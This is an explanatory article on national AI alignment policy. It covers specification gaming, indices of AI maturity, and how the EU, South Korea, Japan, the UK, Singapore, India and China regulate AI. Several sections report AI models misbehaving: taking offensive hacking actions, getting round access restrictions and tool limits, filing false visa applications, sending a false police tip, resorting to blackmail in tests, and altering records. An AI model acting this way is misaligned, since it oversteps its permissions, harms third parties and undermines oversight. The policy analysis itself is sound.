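# National AI alignment policy in countries with different AI maturity and legal systems

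## What counts as AI alignment policy

An AI system is aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is supervising it. It is misaligned if it pursues goals they did not intend, or if it gets the right result by means they would have ruled out. AI alignment policy is government action meant to make AI systems aligned, or to limit the harm when they are not.

Alignment was for years the concern of a few academics and company researchers. Governments took it up in the 2020s, as companies began to sell systems that browse the web, write and run software, and carry out long tasks largely on their own. Countries started from very unequal positions. A few, chiefly the United States and China, are home to the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all other countries import those models and have little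 say in how the developers make them. Legal systems and administrations differ just as much. Alignment policy may take the form of a research grant in one country and a clause in a purchasing contract in another, but much of what governments publish about AI is not alignment policy.

### Why alignment is an unsolved problem

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the model attempts a task, a scoring process rates the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. The difficulty is that a developer may want sound, honest software from the model but has to reward something measurable, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. A good program will pass, but a program that exploits a flaw in the tests sometimes will too,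 and training strengthens whichever the model happened to produce. This is usually called specification gaming. Researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describe it as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. They compare it to scientists who turn out many weak papers because publishing advances their careers.

Developers also have to find out what a model has learned, but its behaviour in a test is only partial evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A model that behaves badly in a test may simply have treated the situation as a simulation. Anthropic checked this in a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models had targeted real systems while working on hacking exercises. Researchers edited the transcript of one run to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. It still took offensive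 actions, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack, but some governments may want models for this kind of work.

Developers can reduce known alignment failures. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on a set of older tests in which frontier models had resorted to blackmail. But its more recent case studies include agents that altered records, hid a change to some code or coached a human to act for them. Researchers look for failures in such case studies, so the results are weak evidence of how common the failures are. They are consistent with the UK government's warning, in its July 2025 press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that current methods for controlling AI are probably not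 good enough for more capable future systems.

### A case from October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form when it should have held back. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used URL shorteners, which replace long web addresses with short ones, to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of this was what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

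Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that a test model had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department processed none of them. It also reported that, in another case, a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

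These count as alignment failures because the conduct strayed far from the task, since nobody at Anthropic wanted a visa. These failures differ from what the company's researchers call agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or to shape an evaluation. Persistence is less dramatic, but it may be harder for a regulator to deal with, because a test for hostile aims alone would pass a model that is merely too eager to finish the job.

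Anthropic says that the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier hacking incidents. Officials of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, however, spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Both descriptions rest largely on what the company found and disclosed. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and reported the visa applications to the State Department on 8 October, about five months after the first one. For now, a government that wants to know how often such incidents happen relies on the developer to look for them and report them.

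Anthropic responded by starting to change Claude's training to make further misbehaviour less likely and by restricting some types of internet access during testing, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The new training is an attempt to align the model, while the access restriction contains the damage if that attempt fails. *Our priority research areas*, the research agenda of the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has the same two parts: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them at all. A definition of alignment policy that left out containment would exclude much of what governments can do today.

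### Telling it apart from other AI policy

As a rough test, a measure counts as alignment policy if it would become unnecessary once every AI system did exactly what its developers and users intended. A measure that would still be just as necessary is some other kind of policy.

AI ethics policy concerns what people should and should not do with AI, such as whether a landlord may screen tenants by algorithm or an employer may monitor staff with a camera that scores their mood. These questions would remain even if AI systems always did what they were told. Ethics policy and alignment policy overlap when a system discriminates even though neither its developer nor the employer using it intended it to. This is both an ethical wrong and an alignment failure, and a country might reasonably address it under either heading.

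AI security policy guards against people with bad intentions, such as thieves who copy a model or criminals who use one to write malware. It is hard to separate from alignment policy. A model that writes malware on request is doing what its user intends, but usually not what its developer intends. For the owner of the server on which Claude ran commands, the event was a security breach whatever the cause. This overlap helps explain why Britain runs its alignment research fund from its AI Security Institute.

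An AI adoption strategy aims to get firms and public offices to use AI. Governments often present adoption and alignment as a single project. The UK government argues that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adoption, lack of trust. It may well be right, but a ministry can also raise adoption with subsidies and training courses without making any system better aligned, which would only put more unreliable systems into use.

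The word "meant" in the definition makes purpose the criterion. The definition therefore includes a useless alignment law but excludes an ordinary rule that public websites must block automated form-filling, even though such a rule might have stopped the visa applications. Counting everything that happens to limit harm from AI would include most of computer security. Purpose is the better criterion for comparing what governments have set out to do, although it is a poor guide to how well protected a country actually is.

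### Three things officials call alignment

The word itself causes trouble, because officials use it for two further things besides a system that does what its developers and users intend.

An AI system can be called "aligned" if its output conforms to values that the state prescribes, as under China's content rules, which require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Alignment can also mean policy coherence, the consistency of a government's own goals, plans and instruments with one another, which does not concern how AI systems behave. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) uses "strategic alignment" in this second sense. It compares national AI strategies from an OECD database and maps which goals had matching instruments. Strategies that aimed at economic competitiveness tended to come with solid innovation funding, while goals about ethical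 AI often lacked matching regulation. The paper gives its sample as "15-20" strategies, which is imprecise for a study that counts connections, so the pattern is better treated as a plausible hypothesis than as a measurement.

An invented case shows how the three senses of alignment can differ. A country's tax office buys a chatbot. The law requires chatbots to give the official line on a disputed border, and this one always does, so it conforms to state values. Then a clerk asks it to find a missing file, and it opens a database it has no permission to access, using a password that another employee had left in a shared folder. Neither the developer nor the clerk intended that, so the chatbot is misaligned. The government also promises chatbots for every ministry in its national strategy, but its budget for the same year closes the office that would have tested them, which is a failure of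 policy coherence. A minister could correctly call the chatbot aligned in the sense that it conforms to state values, but that kind of alignment does not protect taxpayers.

Conversely, a model that answers every question as its developer and user want, including questions about the border, is aligned but may be illegal.

In what follows, "alignment" on its own always means that a system does what its developers and users intend.

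### Whose values a national programme may write in

Even that plain meaning is incomplete, because developers and users do not always intend the same thing. In June 2026, Anthropic was worried about AI speeding up the development of more AI, so it limited its model Claude Fable 5's help with such work without telling the people who asked for it. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, which lists three methods: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, or retraining a small part of it. A user could therefore receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected, and the company later backed down.

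Fable 5 did what its developer intended but failed its user, so it is unclear whether to call it misaligned. The share of traffic affected was tiny, but its size doesn't matter because no user could tell whether an answer fell within it. A secretly weakened answer also looks the same from outside as a careless or misaligned one. Breunig describes a wave of later complaints that Claude was silently sabotaging people's machine-learning projects, and the history of hidden limits makes such complaints harder to dismiss. When Anthropic launched a later model, Fable 5.2, it announced that it had held back certain research skills during training, so users who dislike that can go elsewhere. It seems reasonable for a developer to narrow what a system does for its users, provided that the developer tells them.

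The state raises the same problem on a larger scale. There is an argument for letting it write values into AI models. Developers already do this when they decide which requests a model refuses, so a country that imports its models leaves those decisions to a foreign company. An elected legislature has a better claim to make them than a company does. The UK government's announcement hints at this view. It describes alignment research as work to make AI "behave as designed" and to ensure that it "always acts in our interests", but these goals diverge when the designer's interests differ from the public's.

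The argument against letting legislatures write values into AI models is that many legislatures are not freely elected, and that later governments would inherit the power. The methods in the Fable 5 system card would work as well for a ministry as for a company. Citizens who got a bland answer about a corruption scandal could not tell whether the model lacked the information or had been made to withhold it.

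A defensible limit is that a programme may include only duties that already bind people and firms under published law, such as the duty not to break into computers or make false statements to the police, and that it must do so openly. Where published law forbids criticism of the ruler, this limit allows a programme to include that ban too, a constitutional problem that no definition of alignment can fix. The disagreement matters less in practice than in philosophy, because hardly any government wants software that files false visa applications, and much of alignment policy can proceed from similar points of agreement.

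### The tools a government has

Five tools cover nearly everything that governments do about alignment.

- Research funding: the state pays for work on methods that developers do not yet have, as Britain does through the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million.
- Testing: a public body puts models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.
- Duties on developers: a law obliges the companies that train models to take stated precautions, and penalises those that do not.
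- Incident reporting: companies have to tell the government when a system has acted in a way that nobody intended.
- Public purchasing: ministries and agencies buy only systems that meet set conditions, which gives even a country without developers of its own some hold over the sellers.

Azin and Zandhessami cite an older scheme that sorts policy instruments by the resource they use: information, legal authority, money or organisation. The scheme helps explain why the tools are not interchangeable. Research funding and purchasing take money. Testing takes an organisation with skilled staff. Imposing duties on developers takes legal authority, which most countries lack in practice over developers abroad. Incident reporting also depends on authority. In October, White House officials told AI companies that notifying the government and putting things right was "not optional". According to Curi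 and colleagues, the officials did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report. The administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name, and without a clear penalty it is hard to say how much has changed.

### Three hard cases

A law that requires labels on deepfakes, meaning synthetic images, audio or video that pass for recordings of real people, belongs with ethics or consumer protection rather than alignment. It deals with deception among people and would be just as necessary if AI systems were perfectly aligned, because a program that produces a fake speech on request is doing what its user intends. But a provision that obliges developers to show that their program attaches the label every time, even when users try to talk it out of doing so, counts as alignment policy. It concerns whether a system behaves as its developer intends, and a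 government would test compliance much as it tests for other alignment failures.

Export controls on advanced chips are harder to classify because governments tend to give several reasons for them at once. A control meant to keep processors from a rival's army is security policy. It would make sense even if every model were perfectly aligned, since a rival's weapons are, if anything, more worrying when they reliably obey. Such a control may also slow the training of frontier models abroad, and so delay a misaligned one, but the definition depends on a policy's purpose, not its side effects. A control would meet the definition if the exporting government granted licences only to buyers who test and contain their models. Where officials give conflicting reasons, the licence conditions are better evidence of a control's purpose than the officials' speeches.

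Whether a content rule for chatbots counts as alignment policy depends on what it targets, rather than on its legal form. A rule against inventing medical dosages targets something that neither developers nor users want, and well-aligned systems would make it redundant. A rule against criticising the head of state targets something that a user may have asked for and a developer may have been happy to supply, so it enforces conformity to state values, whatever the ministry calls it. But a regulator would enforce both rules in much the same way, by asking a model many questions and ordering changes when the answers break the rule. A country that has trained staff to do this for censorship may therefore already have some of the skills that an alignment programme needs.

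## National AI maturity and how it is measured

How much alignment work a country can take on depends on its national AI maturity, meaning its separate capacities to build, use and govern AI. Building AI takes computing power, researchers, investors and firms that train models. Using it takes offices and businesses with decent data, working digital services and staff who know what a system is good for. Governing it takes laws and regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills and legal powers a state needs to apply its rules. Several organisations publish indices that combine some or all of these capacities into one score per country, but a single score omits most of what a government would need to know to plan alignment work.

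### Three capacities that come apart

The capacity to build AI is by far the most concentrated aspect of AI maturity. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and Peking University score 46 countries on AI innovation every year. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the United States scored 78.44 points in the latest edition, China 60.49 and the third-placed country about 40. The American lead over China has shrunk to 18 points and is now smaller than China's lead over third place.

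The capacities to use and govern AI are more widespread. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), of the British consultancy Oxford Insights, scored 195 governments for the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. Four of the index's six pillars roughly match the three capacities, although the "development and diffusion" pillar also covers the spread of AI through the economy, which is partly about use.

| Country | Overall rank | AI infrastructure (build) | Development and diffusion (build) | Public sector adoption (use) | Governance (govern) |
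|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| China | 8 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 49.0 | 91.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 73.8 | 57.3 | 97.3 | 72.5 |
| Estonia | 21 | 54.3 | 46.0 | 99.6 | 90.0 |
| Rwanda | 74 | 33.9 | 29.4 | 53.6 | 78.8 |
| Uganda | 113 | 33.9 | 20.9 | 70.8 | 45.8 |

Estonia has the highest adoption score of any government, but its building scores are just over half those of the United States. Rwanda scores higher than Canada on governance but less than half as high on infrastructure. Uganda scores reasonably well on adoption but poorly on everything else.

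Uganda also scores more than 20 points higher than China on adoption, which is hard to believe. The gap arises partly because the adoption pillar relies on online public services, which a government can run well with little AI. Iida and colleagues also warn that the index probably understates China's position, because outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government does with AI. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a country lacks what the index measures.

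AI use is hard to count even in open countries. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* reports on a survey of 60 economies in which officials often used AI informally, for individual tasks, and before there was any official guidance. An inventory of approved projects would miss the clerk who pastes a case file into a chatbot. This gap matters for alignment because nobody has tested the chatbot for that job or will notice when it goes wrong.

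### How the weights decide the ranking

Compilers of an index first put all their indicators on a common scale, usually 0 to 100, because they cannot add data centres to opinion polls. They then give each indicator a weight and add up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

S is the country's score, each x is its result on one indicator, and each w is that indicator's weight. The weights add up to 1. Data cannot determine the weights, so the compilers have to decide how much each indicator matters.

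Of two hypothetical countries, Varen has several AI companies and a weak regulator, while Tolmar has few AI companies and a good regulator.

| | Build | Use | Govern | Score with equal weights | Score with half the weight on governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varen | 80 | 65 | 30 | 58.3 | 51.3 |
| Tolmar | 35 | 60 | 75 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

In the last column, building and using each count for a quarter of the score and governing counts for half, so Varen's score is 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 65 + 0.5 × 30, or about 51.3. With the same underlying scores, Varen leads by under two points with equal weights and trails by ten with the last column's weights.

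Another drawback of a weighted sum is that a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. Varen's data centres raise its total score but don't give it the ability to inspect models. Much alignment work needs several capacities at once. A testing team, for example, needs both computers and access to the model. A country's lowest score may therefore be more informative than its average.

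Weights also affect real rankings. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, Oxford Insights used plain averages throughout its 2024 index. It seems to have used a different method in 2025. A plain average of the six published pillar scores would put Denmark fifth in the world, but it ranks eleventh. Denmark scores lower than every top-ten country on both of the building pillars, so Oxford Insights probably gave those pillars extra weight. Giving more weight to regulators than to data centres would be just as justified and could move Denmark back up.

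Small changes in rank deserve even less attention. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) put the Philippines 49th, China sixth and South Korea eighth, in line with the December 2025 edition of the index. Oxford Insights then found errors in its scores and issued a corrected edition a month later, which ranked the Philippines 43rd, China eighth and South Korea fifth.

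### Indices compiled from public records

The AGILE Index has the most detailed published method. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 countries on 43 indicators, which range from patents and supercomputers to the existence of a national strategy and the share of older people who use the internet. It groups the indicators into 17 dimensions and then into four pillars: how developed a country's AI is, how favourable its conditions for governance are, which policy instruments it has, and how effective its governance is. Zeng, Lu and colleagues work at Beijing research institutes, with Chinese public funding.

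To put such different indicators on one scale, they use the formula 25 × (x − μ) / σ + 50, where x is the country's figure, μ is the average of all countries and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries are spread. If the average is 40 and the standard deviation is 20, a country with 60 gets 75 points. Scores are limited to the range 0 to 100. For many indicators, they average a country's score for its total with its score per head or relative to GDP, so that large countries do not rank high on size alone. If a figure is missing, they project it from the previous year's figure or estimate it from the country's related scores, which assumes that a country's unknown results resemble its known ones.

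Zeng and colleagues then take simple averages of the indicators to score each dimension, of the dimensions to score each pillar, and of the pillars to get the final score. This produces some odd weights. The pillar on conditions for governance has only two dimensions, and one of them consists of a single indicator, the number of recorded AI incidents, which therefore carries an eighth of the index's nominal weight. More incidents mean a lower score. They reason that a country with many incidents has a more urgent need for governance, which is fair. But incident databases contain only what people report, so a government that required companies to disclose their failures, as an alignment programme might, could lose points for it.

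The effectiveness pillar has a different weakness. It includes polls on whether people find AI products exciting and trust the companies behind them. Public enthusiasm is a poor sign that AI is well governed, since people can trust an untrustworthy system. Poorer countries average slightly higher than rich ones on this pillar, 46 against 43, which the paper attributes partly to greater public acceptance of AI.

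The Oxford index is broader, with 69 indicators, and has a different purpose. It is meant to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Besides the four pillars in the table above, it includes "policy capacity", which covers plans, resources and international cooperation, and "resilience", which covers a society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, including new risks to national security. Serbia and the United Kingdom both get full marks for policy capacity, but Serbia scores only 35.8 on development and diffusion. A perfect score for policy capacity does not show that a country has many people who could examine an AI model.

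The two indices can give sharply different results for the same country. Zeng and colleagues class Ireland among their "Governance Shortfallers", countries whose AI research and industry are ahead of their policy instruments. In the Oxford index, Ireland has the highest governance score in the world. The AGILE data are somewhat older, and a country can have decent governance that still falls short of its level of development. Even so, the choice of index can change how Ireland's governance is judged.

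### Measures that rely on experts and officials

The Global Index on Responsible AI relies on local experts. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, hired one in each of 135 countries for the 2026 edition, and they collected more than 68,000 data points, according to its press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The data cover government policy, civil society work and wider enabling conditions, across subjects that include public services, labour and safety. The researchers record whether a country has a rule separately from whether anyone is carrying it out. A yes-or-no indicator for published documents cannot show this difference.

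This index scores countries on human rights, and its ranking is very different from the Oxford index's. Kyrgyzstan, which ranks 119th in the Oxford index, scores 51.6 points here, well ahead of China (43.6) and just behind the United States (53.3). Nigeria ranks 38th of 135 countries in this index and 70th of 195 in the Oxford index. *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (Whitehead, 2026) distinguishes in its headline between governing AI responsibly and deploying it.

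The centre's view of safety also limits how well its index measures alignment. As a human rights organisation, it reasonably criticises governments for treating AI safety as a technical problem while neglecting harms such as surveillance and AI-assisted violence. But technical safeguards are a large part of alignment work, so a country might get much better at alignment without rising far in this ranking.

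The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, bases its government AI maturity score on a survey of governments themselves. Its *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that governments earn points for having a strategy for AI in the public sector, bodies that oversee or advise on it, and transparency about the algorithms they use, and for using AI in administration, policymaking and public services. Estonia, France, South Korea and the United Kingdom consistently do well, and France meets all of these criteria.

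This score covers only AI inside central government, not a country's control over the companies that train models. Germany did not take part in the survey, and neither did the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, so neither country has a score. The survey relies on self-reporting by officials, who know things about their projects that no outsider could find but also have every reason to present them well.

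The maturity score is easy to confuse with the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) introduced in February to measure countries' overall AI capabilities. The index uses 28 indicators in five policy areas to track how far countries carry out the OECD's recommendation on AI.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, does not rank countries. Each country completes a long questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, and the result describes that country's strengths and gaps, so UNESCO does not have to choose weights. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes these assessments as focusing on law, the economy and technological infrastructure. Zeng and colleagues match 12 of their 17 dimensions to items in the methodology, including research, legislation and industry. They list no match for risk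 exposure, impact assessment or technical standards, the dimensions closest to alignment. This is weak evidence of what the questionnaire omits, but UNESCO designed it for the ethics of AI, and a country could complete it without learning whether it is able to test an AI model.

### Does capability limit what a country can choose?

Cai and Guan object to rankings because they imply that every country is following the same path. They instead sort developing countries by capability and orientation. They assess capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions. They use three levels, from low to medium-high, and omit a "high" level because almost no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in every area. Orientation refers to a country's priorities as they appear in its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships.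 Combining the two dimensions gives four main types of country.

- Development-first: most members of the African Union, which want AI mainly for farming, schools, health care and public services.
- Rule-balancing: the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, which uses soft law, meaning guidance without legal penalties, to keep some room between American, European and Chinese rules.
- Sovereignty-shaping: India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which build infrastructure of their own and try to influence international rules.
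- External-embedding: Pacific and Caribbean island states, which largely adopt templates written elsewhere.

Their central claim is that capability limits what a country can do, and that preferences matter only within those limits. This is plainly right for work that needs equipment or specialists. A government without engineers or computing power cannot test a frontier model, however much it wants to. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They agree that national capability shows which commitments are feasible, but they leave it out of their policy scores because they hold that it does not determine the quality of regulation.

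The Oxford scores show that countries with similar capacity to build AI can differ widely on governance. Rwanda and Iraq have almost the same infrastructure score (33.9 and 33.4), and Iraq is slightly ahead on development and diffusion. But Rwanda scores 78.8 on governance and Iraq scores 24.9, a gap that the capacity to build AI does not explain.

The United States offers a similar example, although it lies outside the group that Cai and Guan classify. It fell from first to second place in the AGILE Index, behind China. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI safety. American capability had not declined, but a new president had changed the policy.

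Cai and Guan count strategies, data protection laws and regulators as part of a country's capability, so they could answer that Rwanda's institutions belong to its capability. But the same law would then be both evidence of capability and one of the choices that capability is supposed to explain, which makes it hard to imagine a case that would count against the claim. A better reply is that the Oxford governance score gives a lot of credit for principles and frameworks, which are easy to adopt, and that Rwanda may run into the boundary when its officials try to apply them.

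Assigning one type to a whole bloc also hides differences between its members. ASEAN includes both Singapore, ranked seventh in the Oxford index, and Myanmar, ranked 173rd. The label "rule-balancing" fairly describes the bloc's joint guidance but gives little idea of what either government could do next year.

A government can best judge how much its capability limits its policy by considering one task at a time. Low capability can prevent a country from running a testing laboratory, but it is a much smaller obstacle to adding a safety clause to a purchasing contract. Even a country in the lowest tier has choices to make about measures like the safety clause, and its low rank doesn't justify delaying them.

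### Looking for alignment capacity in the indices

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides the indices into those about development, adoption and preparedness and those about governance, ethics and democratic values. Neither group is about alignment, and none of the measures above was designed to show what alignment work a government could do. Some of their individual indicators are still useful if a government reads them separately from the total score.

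The best indicator for research funding is AGILE's count of publications on AI safety and security, added in 2025. It gives a rough idea of whether a country has researchers whom a grant could support. The count has only about 1.7% of the nominal weight in the overall score, less than a seventh of the incident count's weight. It also combines safety with security, so a country with many network security specialists could look well prepared for alignment research. AGILE identifies papers on AI governance by words in the title, such as "privacy" or "transparency". If it identified safety papers in a similar way, the count will have missed alignment research with purely technical titles.

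None of the published indicators described here gives the number of public employees who could design and run an evaluation. The nearest substitute for a measure of testing capacity is membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a public body that evaluates advanced models and researches their risks, whether its name uses "safety" or "security". Zeng and colleagues count participation in the network's first meeting, but only as one of nine items within a single indicator of international engagement. Iida and colleagues note that Kenya is the only member in sub-Saharan Africa. Kenya's infrastructure score is 39.2, so membership does not require much computing power. Membership gives a government useful contacts and perhaps methods to borrow, but it does not prove that the country can run an evaluation by itself.

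Computing power looks easier to measure, since AGILE includes the total capacity of each country's supercomputers. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a machine's published ranking does not show that it is suitable for training AI models or that outside researchers may use it. They also note that a government with substantial public computing power can support independent testing directly. The relevant measure for an alignment programme is therefore the computing time that public testers can book, which can be zero even when the national total is large.

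A government needs to know whether any AI developers are based in its country before it imposes duties on them. AGILE's count of large-scale AI systems by country is a fair guide, because it assigns each system to the country where the lead organisation is based. A country with a high count is likely to be a host country, where frontier developers are based and the state can regulate them directly.

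Countries that import their models will find the OECD's survey more useful. Of the 36 member countries with data, 21 give their public bodies central support for buying AI, 14 require a risk assessment before a government system goes into use, and 11 carry out audits afterwards. Any ministry could start such checks on the systems it already has. The figures are only a rough guide, because a risk assessment may thoroughly cover privacy or discrimination but not test whether the system opens files it has no permission to read.

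A government that wants to know what alignment work it could do will have to make its own inventory. It could start by finding out how many of its staff can write a test for a model, how much computing time they can get, which developers would give them access, and who would read an incident report.

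## How legal frameworks differ

A government with an inventory like that knows what alignment work it could carry out, but its law determines what it can demand of developers. One government may be able to fine a company that releases a model without testing it, while another with equally good engineers can only publish advice. Laws also differ in which companies they cover and when those companies' duties begin. Timing matters a lot for alignment because a model can misbehave in its developer's own tests long before anyone buys it.

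### Binding force, breadth, trigger and enforcer

A court or regulator can enforce hard law but not soft law, which is not binding. An AI statute is not necessarily hard law, because a parliament can pass one without penalties, as Japan's did.

Legal frameworks differ in breadth. A horizontal law applies to AI across the economy, while a sectoral law covers one field, such as banking or medicine. *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Gasser, 2024) maps national approaches by how binding they are, from soft to hard, and by breadth, from sectoral to horizontal. The World Bank lists four approaches: industry self-governance, soft law, hard law and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a system under controlled conditions before wider use. Both schemes help to sort documents, but a developer could not use either to work out when a duty starts.

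AI laws differ in what triggers a legal duty. Some duties begin with use, for instance when an employer screens applicants with an AI system. Others begin when training a model takes more than a set number of computing operations, or when a company puts a product on the market. Suppose a company trains a very large model, lets its own engineers use it for a year and never sells it. A law on hiring software would not apply. A duty triggered by computing power alone would apply as soon as training crossed the threshold, while a duty triggered by release might never apply.

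Enforcement may fall to a central office, a ministry, a group of existing regulators or no one. This affects alignment work because a data protection authority and an office staffed by machine-learning engineers would look for different things in the same model.

### Seven systems compared

The table follows Prabhakar and colleagues' account of the law as of 15 August 2026. The United States is missing because it has no comprehensive federal AI statute and leaves many binding rules to its states.

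| Jurisdiction | Binding force | Breadth | What triggers duties | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding, with fines | One general law | Release or first use, with extra duties for the largest models | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| South Korea | Binding | One general law | Use in sensitive fields, 10^26 operations, or some AI-generated output | National government |
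| Japan | A statute without fines | One general law and sector guidance | Nothing that leads to a penalty | National government, through requests and publicity |
| United Kingdom | Binding only through existing law | By sector | Whatever triggers the existing law | Existing regulators |
| Singapore | Voluntary, beside binding sector law | General frameworks | A firm's choice to adopt them | Nobody, for the frameworks |
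| India | Voluntary, beside binding data law | General guidelines | Handling personal data, under the data law | Nobody, for the guidelines |
| China | Binding | Several linked rules | Mainly offering a service to the public | Several agencies |

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Regulation 2026/1744 later changed when several duties apply to "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses. The Commission shares enforcement with national authorities, which many member states were late to appoint.

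The most important part of the Act for alignment concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, monitor the models after release and report serious incidents. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) points out that developers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duties once a model is on sale. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can lift the presumption or extend it to other models. About a dozen suppliers worldwide have models above that threshold, according to inno3's *Open source and AI*.

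South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses a computing threshold, but sets it ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The threshold is part of the Act's definition of "high-performance" AI, which carries different duties from "high-impact" AI, the category for systems used in specified consequential fields. The Act also requires certain foreign providers to appoint a representative in Korea. Because the country imports many of its models, this modest rule gives officials a local contact for those providers.

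The two thresholds can produce different answers for the same model. One that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would come under the EU presumption but fall well short of the Korean line. Some capable models fall below both. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 10^10 chip-seconds. Assuming that each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total would be:

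10^10 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^24 operations

That is less than half the EU threshold and 4% of the Korean one. Yet DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that further training could produce strong reasoning. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but the size of a training run only roughly indicates what a model can do, and doesn't indicate whether it is aligned. The Commission's power to add models below the threshold is therefore useful.

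Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. The government can ask companies for information, issue guidance and publicize non-compliance, but the Act contains no fines or criminal penalties for private firms.

Britain has no general AI law or general AI regulator. In a 2023 White Paper, the government asked existing bodies, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority, to apply five principles within their current powers, the first of which is safety, security and robustness. These bodies know their own fields well, but a frontier model does not belong to any one field. The AI Security Institute studies such models, but it is not a regulator.

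Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, which its agencies can update faster than a parliament can amend a law. Its Model AI Governance Framework describes how a company should organise human involvement and internal controls, and a companion scheme, AI Verify, sets out how to test a system and report the results. In January 2026 the government added a framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out several steps by themselves using other software. Few governments have published anything that addresses unintended actions so directly. However, Prabhakar and colleagues caution that a general duty to manage risk can cover agents without mentioning them.

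India's voluntary AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 propose an incident database and an AI safety institute, both of which would be useful for alignment. The binding rules India issued the same month concern personal data, and their main duties take effect in phases.

China has no single AI law, but it has many binding rules. It regulated synthetic media in 2022 and public generative AI services in 2023, added labelling duties in September 2025 and put AI provisions into its Cybersecurity Law from January 2026. Providers have duties on training data, security assessment and content. This system lets regulators add narrow rules quickly, though outsiders may struggle to determine the full extent of the duties. In November 2026 the government said it would speed up AI legislation. A comprehensive law might make the extent of these duties clearer. It would do more for alignment if it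 also covered models that companies use only in-house, since the generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public.

### One duty in four systems

A government might want developers to test each new model for unintended autonomous behaviour before release. For example, a tester could give the model a task it cannot complete within its permissions and watch whether it stops or looks for a way round them. The consequences of skipping this test would vary greatly between countries.

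| Jurisdiction | Where the duty would sit | Whom it would bind | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Article 55 of the AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, including foreign ones | An investigation and a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales |
| Japan | Guidance under the AI Promotion Act | Nobody on pain of a penalty | A request for information, further guidance and publicity |
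| United Kingdom | A sector regulator's reading of the safety principle | Firms that the regulator already supervises | Whatever that regulator's existing powers allow |
| Singapore | The framework for agentic AI | Firms that choose to follow it | No penalty under the framework |

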